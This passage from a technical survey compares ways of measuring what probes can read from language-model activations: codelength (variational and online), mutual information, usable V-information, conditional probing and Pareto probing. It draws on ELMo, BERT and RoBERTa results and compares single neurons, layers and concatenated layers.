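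$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[L_{\text{labels}}(\theta)\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the fitted distribution has moved from the prior, and is the description length of the probe. The other term is the average of $L_{\text{labels}}(\theta)$ over the fitted distribution, where $L_{\text{labels}}(\theta)$ is the description length of the labels given the weights $\theta$, as in the two-part code.

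To see where the KL term comes from, suppose the sender draws weights $\theta$ at random from $\beta$ and transmits them to a precision $\epsilon$. Encoding each weight under the prior $\alpha$ takes $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\epsilon)$ bits. But the sender can use the bits of some other message to make the random draw. After decoding the labels, the receiver can repeat the training, work out $\beta$ and recover $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\epsilon)$ of those bits for each weight. The precision cancels out, leaving a net length of $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$ bits. The average of this length over $\beta$ is the KL divergence.

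If the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, and the fitted distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the weight costs

$$\log_2\frac{\tau}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2-\tau^2}{2\tau^2\ln 2}$$

bits. When the data fix the weight to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the left term gives the half-log rule again. When the data leave it as uncertain as it was before training, the cost is zero.

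Correlated neurons therefore cost less. For linear regression with a normal prior, one can average over all possible weights exactly, and the cost of the probe's flexibility comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \log_2\left(1+\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $s_j^2$ is again the sum of squared activations along the $j$-th principal direction, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In the earlier example of 768 neurons with 50 strong directions ($s_j^2 = 100\lambda$) and 718 weak ones ($s_j^2 = \lambda/100$), this is about 172 bits. If all 768 directions were strong, it would be 2,557. An exact copy of a neuron adds at most half a bit.

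Voita and Titov use a simpler $\beta$ that treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent that only the sum of two copies' weights matters. Under a fixed normal prior, the sender also has to specify quite precisely that an unneeded input's weight is near zero, since a random weight would add noise to the predictions. Voita and Titov therefore use priors under which removing a neuron altogether takes few bits. Training can then drop a copy or an irrelevant input instead of encoding its weights.

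### The online code

The online code never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code. Both people train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

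$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S = n$.

Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total sent with each block, so the eleventh block completes the dataset. In the tagging example, the first 950 labels take 5.2 kbits regardless of the input. A probe trained on those 950 then encodes the next 950, and this continues until a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half. If a probe learns from few examples, the early blocks take fewer bits.

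One can still estimate the probe's description length by subtracting the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final probe from the total codelength. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the learning curve and its final loss.

With an online code, an extra input matters only if it slows learning. A near-copy of a neuron barely changes the predictions of a probe with an L2 penalty, so it barely changes the codelength. Without a penalty, the half-log rule can return. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) bound the extra length of an online code for a family of simple models that includes the normal distribution. If the model is correct, their bound contains $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ for each parameter. An online code therefore avoids overcounting redundant parameters only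 if the training procedure leaves the extra freedom unused.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) tested the effect of unneeded inputs directly in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. They superimposed three handwritten digits as the red, green and blue channels of one image and used the red digit as the label. They then trained networks on 100,000 such images using the red channel alone, red and green, or all three. The final held-out results were almost the same, but the online codelength was about 430 bits shorter with red alone. Most of that difference built up over the first 2,000 or so images, while the other networks were learning to ignore the distracting digits.

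These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, so an extra channel adds few weights. A linear probe gains one weight per class for every extra pixel, so its codelength would probably rise by more.

### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, with real tags and with a random tag for each word type. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which does not use context. The probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracies are percentages on the test set, and codelengths are in kbits.

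| Layer | Accuracy: real | Control | Variational: real | Control | Online: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to send. Voita and Titov take codelength to be the correct measure here, and accuracy to be misleading.

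Much of that difference is built into the labels, though. Suppose the training set has 40,000 word types and each random tag has 4 bits of entropy. The receiver can't infer these tags from the activations, so encoding the control labels takes at least 160 kbits on average, even if the network identifies every word perfectly. Real tags have no such minimum, so the longer control code is weak evidence that codelength corrects for probe size.

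Codelength also doesn't settle which of the two contextual layers represents parts of speech better. On real tags, layer 1 has the shorter code by 18 or 19 kbits. But Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher for layer 2, and so is its equivalent in bits. The variational codelength for the control task exceeds that for the real tags by 509 kbits at layer 2 and 385 kbits at layer 1. As with accuracy, layer 1's shorter code may come partly from word identity, which is easier to extract there.

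#### Pruned probes

The variational method removes unneeded neurons, which shows how large a probe each task required. The original probe had 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 2,069,000 weights. The weight counts in the table follow from the 45 tags and the layer sizes that remain after pruning.

| Layer and task | Inputs kept | Hidden units kept | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
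| 0, real | 406 | 33 and 49 | 17,220 |
| 0, control | 427 | 214 and 137 | 126,861 |
| 1, real | 664 | 55 and 35 | 40,020 |
| 1, control | 824 | 272 and 260 | 306,548 |
| 2, real | 750 | 75 and 41 | 61,170 |
| 2, control | 815 | 308 and 481 | 420,813 |

The random tags mostly required more hidden units, and the number of inputs changed much less. The table also shows that the half-log rule can be far off. It gives about 20,500 kbits for the original probe, while the variational code for layer 1 encodes both the probe and the tags in 85 kbits. Even counting only the 40,020 remaining weights, the rule gives 397 kbits.

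#### Probe settings and random seeds

Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, the control accuracy exceeded the real accuracy in eight of them, but the control codelength was always longer. On real tags, the variational codelength for layer 1 stayed between 82 and 85 kbits. Reducing the two hidden layers from 1,000 to 50 units removed 97% of the weights but shortened the code by only 1 kbit. This is better evidence than the control task that codelength corrects for probe size, at least in the hidden layers. All ten probes had the same 1,024 inputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether codelength corrects equally well for input size.

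The control codelengths were much less stable. For layer 1, they ranged from 468 to 648 kbits with the variational code and from 477 to 790 with the online code, and the smallest probes had the longest codes.

Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2. One seed gave 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' codelengths differed clearly across five seeds.

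#### Randomly initialised ELMo

For the comparison with an untrained network, Voita and Titov used a larger dataset, with 2,070,382 tagged words and 48 labels. They kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. At layer 1, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. The online codelength was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 kbits for the random one, and the variational codelengths were 209 and 273 kbits.

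They argue that codelength shows a difference that accuracy does not, but this partly depends on how one reads the accuracies. The random network makes almost twice as many errors as the trained one (4.3% against 2.2%), while its online code is only 1.5 times as long. The embedding layer alone needs 462 kbits. Adding context saves 270 kbits in the trained network and 168 in the random one, or 62% as much. A large part of the saving from context therefore doesn't require training the layers that add it.

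The two codes agreed on most tasks but not all. On the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained network had a slightly longer variational code than the random network (56.8 against 54.3 kbits) but a shorter online code (55 against 65). On classifying the relation between two words, layer 1 had a slightly shorter variational code than layer 2, but a slightly longer online code. Blier and Ollivier had found a much larger disagreement on images. For handwritten digits, their best variational code took 22.2 kbits and the online code took 4.1. Voita and Titov suspect that the older variational method caused this larger gap.

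### What the codelength depends on

Each of these codelengths is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible message. A concatenated probe may therefore have a longer code than a layer probe because the prior or training procedure suits it less well.

Description length depends on feature scale, for example. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with a fitted mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to encode. If the experimenter divides the neuron's activations by 10, the weight's mean and standard deviation must be ten times as large to give the same predictions, and encoding it takes 75 bits, although the information in the neuron is unchanged. Scale also affects the online code, because a limited number of training steps may not be enough for a weight to become large enough. Concatenated layers are particularly affected, because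 activations can be far larger in some layers than in others. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance, with the same procedure at every input size, removes the most obvious differences in scale.

For the online code, *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings as part of the model. In principle, the codelength should therefore include the bits needed to specify these choices. Identifying the best of 50 settings takes only $\log_2 50$, or about 6 bits, so tuning each input size separately adds little to codelengths measured in kilobits.

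Overfitting in the early blocks is a more serious problem. After the first block, the concatenated probe has 9,984 inputs and only 950 training examples. If it gives the correct tag a probability of one in 100,000, encoding that tag takes 17 bits, three times as many as under the uniform code. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) reports that large networks can overfit severely at this stage, and remedies this by calibrating their confidence. Bornschein and colleagues describe a version for block-wise training that sets aside 10% of the data sent so far and uses it to fit a single number that scales all the probe's scores up or down. Without such a step, a probe with a large input might have a long code only because it was overconfident.

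#### Dataset size

The number of labels matters even with a perfect training procedure, because learning adds to the description length once, while prediction errors add to it with every label. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example that compares a noisy copy of a yes-or-no label with $d$ raw bits. The label indicates whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of those bits is odd. A probe needs about $d$ examples to find the subset by solving equations.

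If the noisy copy is right 90% of the time, encoding the labels with it always takes 0.47 bits per label. Encoding them with the raw bits takes about 1 bit per label until the probe has found the rule, and nothing afterwards. With 768 raw bits, this second code becomes the shorter one after about 1,640 labels, and with 9,984 it does so after about 21,300. In the same network, a single neuron can therefore beat a whole layer on a small dataset and lose to it on a larger one.

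Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in real data when they compared ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging, measuring codelengths in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 labels, the embedding layer had the shortest code, although the probe on layer 1 already had a slightly lower loss. With the larger dataset, layer 1 was clearly ahead.

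Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing input sizes. They classified handwritten digits from 8 numbers produced by a network trained to generate digits, from the 784 raw pixels, or from 784 numbers produced by a network trained on other images. The 8 numbers had the shortest code with 60 labels, and the other network's 784 numbers had the shortest with 31,936. By then the probe on the pixels had a lower loss than the probe on the 8 numbers, but its code was still slightly longer (5,002 against 4,898 nats) because the code length included its higher losses from when it had few labels.

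Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that fix the quality of the probe instead of the number of labels. The experimenter chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of examples the probe needs to reach it. The surplus description length adds up the loss above $\varepsilon$ along the way:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\left[L(i)-\varepsilon\right]_+,$$

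where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new examples after training on $i$ examples, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

For ELMo with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ nats, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. The probe on layer 0 never reached the target, so its surplus is known only to be above 40,883 nats. With 461 labels, no layer reached the target, and the measures gave only lower limits for all three. Reporting limits seems better than declaring a winner too early.

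The choice of $\varepsilon$ can still determine which input size scores best. A probe on a single neuron may need the fewest examples to reach a lenient target but never reach a strict one. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that both measures depend on the probe and its training procedure.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss that the trained model reaches on test data, so they don't have to choose a target. They developed the measure to estimate how much a language model learns from its training labels during fine-tuning. Using it to rank input sizes would be misleading, because the excess is near zero both for a neuron from which a probe learns nothing and for an input that lets the probe predict well almost from the start. One would have to report the final loss alongside it.

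### Comparing neurons, layers and joined layers

No published study seems to report codelengths for single neurons, whole layers and concatenated layers together. *How Much is Left?* (2026) makes part of this comparison, but with prediction error. Its probes estimate how many more tokens the language model Qwen3-4B will produce while answering a maths problem. Average error levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third of the network, and a probe on all layers outperforms a probe on any single layer. Codelength could show whether the concatenated layers still do better after accounting for how hard they are to learn from.

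Other studies have used the online code on inputs of different sizes. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) predicted writers' age or gender from language models of several sizes, and found the same general trends with codelength as with ordinary probe scores. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used much smaller inputs in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They tested whether the 3, 5 or 9 highest importance scores in an explanation reveal if a model answered from a supplied text or from memory. They report codelength per example alongside mutual information because they consider their mutual information estimate prone to overfitting.

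*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines online codelength with control tasks to study a time series model. It counts a probe as selective only if the probe cannot compress the control labels at all. All the ELMo probes above would fail this test, since their control codes are at most 1,016 kbits across the ten settings, compared with 5,200 for the uniform code. Those control labels are compressible by design because each word keeps the same random tag whenever it recurs, so the requirement only makes sense when the random labels are not grouped in this way.

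A method from Li, Bornschein and Hutter could combine probes on all three input sizes in a single code. They run several probes side by side and let the code switch between them as the data accumulate, so that a simple probe can encode the early labels and a complex one the later labels. They used it for probes of different depths on image networks, but the probes could also differ in input. By their bound, switching twice among three probes adds at most about 42 bits over 950,028 labels. The switch points would show how many labels a probe on a layer needs before it outperforms one on the best neuron, and how many a probe on the concatenated layers needs before it outperforms the one on a single layer.

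## Mutual information and usable information

Selectivity and codelength both depend on how a particular probe learns. Pimentel and colleagues instead want to measure how much information about the label the activations contain, which doesn't depend on the probe. They use a probe only to estimate this amount, so they prefer a large probe if it gives a better estimate. But one neuron and a whole network can contain almost the same amount of information about the label, so later proposals measure only the information that a limited probe can use.

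### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label $T$ is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to send it:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the 16 part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, a little below the 4 bits of 16 equally common tags. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the activations $R$. Mutual information is the difference:

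$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

It is zero when the activations are independent of the label, and equals $H(T)$ when they determine it.

The earlier example of plural nouns shows how mutual information differs from accuracy. A quarter of all words are plural nouns, so the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the noun neuron's value determines the label for the half of words that are not nouns and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each noun. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.5 bits and the mutual information 0.31 bits. Yet a probe on this neuron reaches 75% accuracy, the same as always answering "no". Adding the plural neuron provides the other 0.5 bits.

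### A lower bound from the probe's loss

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$, so nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly. But a probe supplies its own probabilities $q(t \mid r)$, and its expected cross-entropy on new examples splits into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(t \mid r)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right] = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

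The KL term is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as the conditional entropy, and

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues' best English probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least $3.61 - 0.23 = 3.38$ bits about the tag.

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the labels, and the highest bound is the most accurate. On this view, the right probe is the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples, whatever its size. Training loss won't do, because a large enough probe can fit even shuffled labels. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

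*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that lower bounds on KL divergence and entropy estimated from $N$ samples cannot exceed the order of $\ln N$. It recommends measuring mutual information as a difference of two entropies, each estimated by minimising cross-entropy, much as Pimentel and colleagues do. The limit hardly matters for tags with less than 4 bits of entropy, but it would matter for the information one whole layer contains about another.

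### Nested inputs

Let $R$ be the smaller input and $E$ the activations that an experimenter adds to it. The chain rule for mutual information states that

$$I(T;R,E) = I(T;R) + I(T;E \mid R),$$

where the last term is the average reduction in uncertainty from learning $E$ when one already knows $R$. It is never negative. A layer therefore never contains less information than one of its neurons, and joined layers never contain less than one of them. If a concatenated probe has a higher held-out loss than a single-layer probe, the cause must lie in the probes or the data.

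The chain rule doesn't limit how much the extra activations can add. The data processing inequality does. For any function $f$,

$$I(T;f(R)) \le I(T;R).$$

A transformer computes layer 1 for the whole sentence from layer 0, layer 2 from layer 1, and so on. Anyone who had all of the sentence's layer-0 vectors could run the network and obtain the rest. Given layer 0, the later layers contain nothing new, so for a probe that reads the whole sequence

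$$I(T;L_0,L_1,\dots,L_{12}) = I(T;L_0).$$

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) mentions that neuroscientists call a related problem "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

At a single position, which is all that most tagging probes read, layer 1 can still add context that the layer-0 vector lacks.

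Joining two contextual layers may not add any information about a word's tag. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two occurrences of words in different contexts get the same vector, which is plausible because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. If the assumption holds, one contextual vector identifies the sentence and the word's position in it. That vector then contains all the information about the tag that the sentence provides, so a second layer adds none.

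The argument holds for any number of dimensions. With unlimited precision, a single contextual neuron would almost never take the same value twice either, so it would contain as much information as the whole network. Real activations have limited precision, but even a 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, far more than there are words in a tagging corpus. Mutual information is therefore almost the same for a neuron, a layer and all layers.

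Suppose a probe on concatenated layers beats a probe on layer 5 at the same position. The gain probably arises because the other layers make the information easier for this kind of probe to extract, or because the larger probe fitted its data better. It probably doesn't show that layer 5 lacked the information, and it cannot show that the other layers contain information absent from the sentence. If the smaller input had been layer 0, the extra context in later layers would also be a good explanation.

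Pimentel and colleagues accept that if probes were perfect, we would learn from probing how much context matters for tags in a language, but we would learn nothing about BERT.

### Control functions and gain

To put an estimate in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare the activations with a reduced version of them. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word type, which removes the context. The gain is the amount of information about the label that this replacement destroys:

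$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Since $\mathbf{c}(R)$ is a function of $R$, the true gain is never negative. It equals the conditional information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, which is the information about $T$ that the activations add beyond the word's fixed vector.

One of their control functions uses fastText, a set of word vectors trained on large amounts of text. Each word has the same fastText vector in every sentence. The table covers six of the eleven languages and gives losses and gains in bits. Its last column concerns dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on.

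| Language | Training words, tags | Loss on tags, BERT | Loss on tags, fastText | Estimated gain, tags | Estimated gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
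| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

On part-of-speech tags, the estimate for BERT was higher only in these four languages and Urdu. On dependency labels, it was higher in all eleven languages, but in five of them by less than 5% of the label entropy.

Pimentel and colleagues describe the largest gain, in English, as 12% more information than fastText. The 12% is a share of the label entropy, which is 4.48 bits. They extracted 4.03 bits from BERT and 3.48 bits from fastText, so BERT gave 16% more than fastText, which is still a modest lead for a task in which context matters a good deal.

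#### Why estimated gains can be negative

Six of the eleven estimated gains on tags are negative, though the true gain cannot be. The reason is that each loss includes its own KL error. If $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ is the difference between the two measured losses, then

$$\mathcal{G} = \hat{\mathcal{G}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText}}.$$

For Turkish, $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ is −0.13. Apart from sampling error in the test set, the BERT probe's KL error must therefore exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data, because a probe has to learn from that data how to recover the word from a contextual vector.

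The amount of data can't be the full explanation, because Marathi has the least and still shows a positive gain. That estimate is rough, though, because the Marathi test set has only 412 words. Input dimensionality may also contribute. Standard fastText vectors have 300 dimensions and multilingual BERT's have 768, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dimensionality from the effects of other differences.

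The same error affects the comparison of one layer with all layers:

$$\text{estimated benefit} = I(T;E \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{layer}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{all}}.$$

With few examples, the concatenated probe has the larger error, so the estimate of the information added by concatenation is too low or even negative. If the single-layer probe is too simple to extract what its layer contains, the estimate is too high. Each loss gives a lower bound on the information in its input, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in information. Trying many probes on each input reduces both errors but does not show how much error remains.

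In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) make this error part of the measure. Their Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in loss that the activations give a reader who has seen only $N$ labelled examples. It starts at zero with no examples and can become negative. They estimated it at 50 dataset sizes, from one example to all the training data. On English dependency labels with little data, it was negative for BERT and two related models but positive for fastText. They attribute the negative values to overfitting in high-dimensional vectors.

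With enough data, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities. Plotting it against dataset size for a neuron, a layer and all layers would show how many examples the probe needs before each larger input is worth using. Codelength sums the losses along a similar curve, so it keeps growing with the dataset.

### Information for a limited reader

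Encrypted messages contain as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue for a measure that depends on the reader. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach:

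$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right].$$

The $\mathcal{V}$-information is again a difference,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without access to $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the input, for example by setting its weights to zero. This guarantees that $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative.

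For example, suppose two neurons in layer 1 are independently on or off with equal probability, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Together the neurons determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But their $\mathcal{V}$-information for linear probes is zero, because no linear probe has a lower expected loss than one that always assigns each label a probability of one half.

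Now suppose that a neuron in layer 2 computes the label. Joining it to the layer-1 neurons raises the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information by one bit and the best possible linear accuracy from 75% to 100%, but adds no mutual information. Computation can create $\mathcal{V}$-information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

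The result depends on $\mathcal{V}$, which Ivanova and colleagues argue should be chosen to suit the research goal. Many neuroscientists use linear decoders to imitate what a later brain region could read, but most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe is an imperfect model of the next layer. A probe on concatenated layers also has a larger input than the next layer, which in a standard transformer receives only the current layer's output. A monitoring tool outside the network can read every layer, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information in the concatenated layers is more relevant to the monitor than to the network's own computation.

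$\mathcal{V}$-information also doesn't correct for input size. It is defined by the best predictor in the family, as if training data were unlimited, so there is no penalty for inputs that are hard to learn from. Information that a probe gains by learning each word's usual tag counts in full. The linear probes on all 9,984 neurons include every linear probe on any one layer's 768, so the concatenated layers can never have less $\mathcal{V}$-information than a single layer.

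Size does affect how reliably one can estimate it. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error using the Rademacher complexity of the family, which reflects how well its members can fit random noise. For linear regression with weights of limited norm, their bound is proportional to $M/\sqrt{N}$, where

$$M = (k_x + k_y)^2 + \log 2\pi,$$

Here $k_x$ is the maximum norm of an activation vector and $k_y$ is the maximum norm of a target. The number of neurons affects the bound only through $k_x$. If the vectors from 13 layers have equal norms, the concatenated vector's norm is $\sqrt{13}$ times as large, and $M$ is almost 13 times as large when $k_x$ is much larger than $k_y$. The same guarantee then requires about 169 times as many examples. Like the VC bound, this bound describes the worst case.

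*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applies the measure to large language models to track how accessible information from the supplied text is at each layer. The paper plots $-H_{\mathcal{V}}$ instead of $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, which ranks the layers identically as long as the labels are the same.

### Conditional probing

Imagine a layer that encodes the part of speech only for words whose identity leaves it open. A probe on that layer would score below a probe on plain word embeddings, although the layer contains exactly what the embeddings lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by giving the probe the baseline $B$ as well as the activations $R$. They extend $\mathcal{V}$-information to several inputs and estimate

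$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B,R).$$

One probe takes as input $[B;R]$, the two vectors concatenated, and the other takes $[B;\mathbf{0}]$, with zeros in place of $R$. If each vector has $d$ entries, both probes formally have $2d$ inputs and the same number of weights.

This padding doesn't give them the same freedom. A weight on an input that is always zero never changes a prediction, so the baseline probe can fit only what a probe on $B$ alone can fit. Hewitt and colleagues note that any constant would work, as would training on $B$ alone. A stricter baseline would fill the second half with the vector $R$ of a randomly chosen other word. Those numbers vary just as much but contain no information about the label. With unlimited data the loss would be the same as with zeros, so any increase in held-out loss comes from fitting $d$ useless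 inputs to limited data.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on RoBERTa, which has the same layer sizes as BERT-base. The table gives the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of 17 part-of-speech tags in bits. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is 0.336 bits when the probe reads only layer 0, the embedding layer.

| Layer | Layer alone | Joined with layer 0 | Lead over layer 0, separate probes | Added to layer 0, conditional probing |
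|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.217 | 0.226 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

Probed separately, the last layer (layer 12) appears to have 0.042 fewer bits of usable information than layer 5. When both probes also receive layer 0, the difference falls to 0.006 bits, so most of the information that became hard to extract by layer 12 was already available in the embeddings (layer 0). In ELMo, conditioning on layer 0 halved layer 1's lead over layer 2 on tags, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity accounts for part of that lead. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

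Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are hard to trust. For named entities, adding layer 0 to layer 8 raised the measured entropy from 0.168 to 0.171, although the true $\mathcal{V}$-entropy cannot rise when a layer is added. Joining layer 0 with a copy of itself left the entropy for tags almost unchanged, at 0.335, but this is weak evidence about the effect of extra inputs because a copy gives the probe no extra freedom to fit the data.

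#### Layer 5 against layers 0 to 12

The same method can compare one layer with all layers. Layer 5 becomes the baseline, and the other 12 layers joined become $R$. The first probe reads 768 activations and 9,216 zeros, and the second reads all 9,984 activations. The quantity of interest is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid L_5) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid L_0,\dots,L_{12}).$$

Hewitt and colleagues joined only pairs of layers, but their results bound how much usable information the other layers add to layer 5. With a linear probe, the entropy is 0.119 bits given layer 5 alone and 0.108 bits given their best pair, layers 0 and 8. Joining all 13 layers can't give a higher entropy than that pair does, so, estimation error aside, the other layers add between 0.011 and 0.119 bits.

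If the probe on all 13 layers reached an entropy of 0.100 bits, the estimated addition would be 0.019 bits. Adding layer 0 alone lowers the entropy from 0.119 to 0.110 bits, so 0.009 of the 0.019 bits are available from a layer computed without context. The other 11 layers would add the remaining 0.010 bits. This split depends on the order, since adding layer 8 first would leave less for layer 0 to add.

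Now suppose the experimenter replaces the zeros with the other layers' activations for a different, randomly chosen word, and the baseline's loss rises from 0.119 to 0.123 bits. Fitting these useless inputs raises the loss by 0.004 bits. If fitting the real inputs raises it by about as much, the other layers' true contribution is closer to 0.023 bits, and the simple comparison understated it.

Repeating the comparison with multilayer perceptron probes would help interpret the result. If the gain disappeared because the layer-5 probe improved, layer 5 must have contained the information in a form that linear probes could not use. If the gain remained, the other layers might still only make the information easier to extract, because no practical probe can use everything in layer 5.

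A gain of 0.019 bits is also hard to judge without knowing how large a gain was possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on conditional probing by adding a ceiling, which is how well the property can be predicted from the full input. Its baseline depends on the research question and need not be another layer. For tagging, one could estimate the ceiling by training a tagger on whole sentences.

### Pareto probing

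In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity, rather than choosing one family of probes in advance. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

They use four measures of complexity:

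- The rank of a linear probe's weight matrix.
- The nuclear norm of that matrix, which is the sum of its singular values.
- The probe's training accuracy when the labels are shuffled among individual words.
- The same training accuracy when the order of the words is shuffled too.

Pimentel and colleagues condense the frontier into one number, the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and there are two optimal probes, one with 70% accuracy at complexity 0.2 and one with 90% at 0.5. The hypervolume is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. For complexity measures without a natural maximum, such as the nuclear norm, the experimenter has to choose a maximum, and the choice affects the hypervolume. They recommend showing the curves alongside the number.

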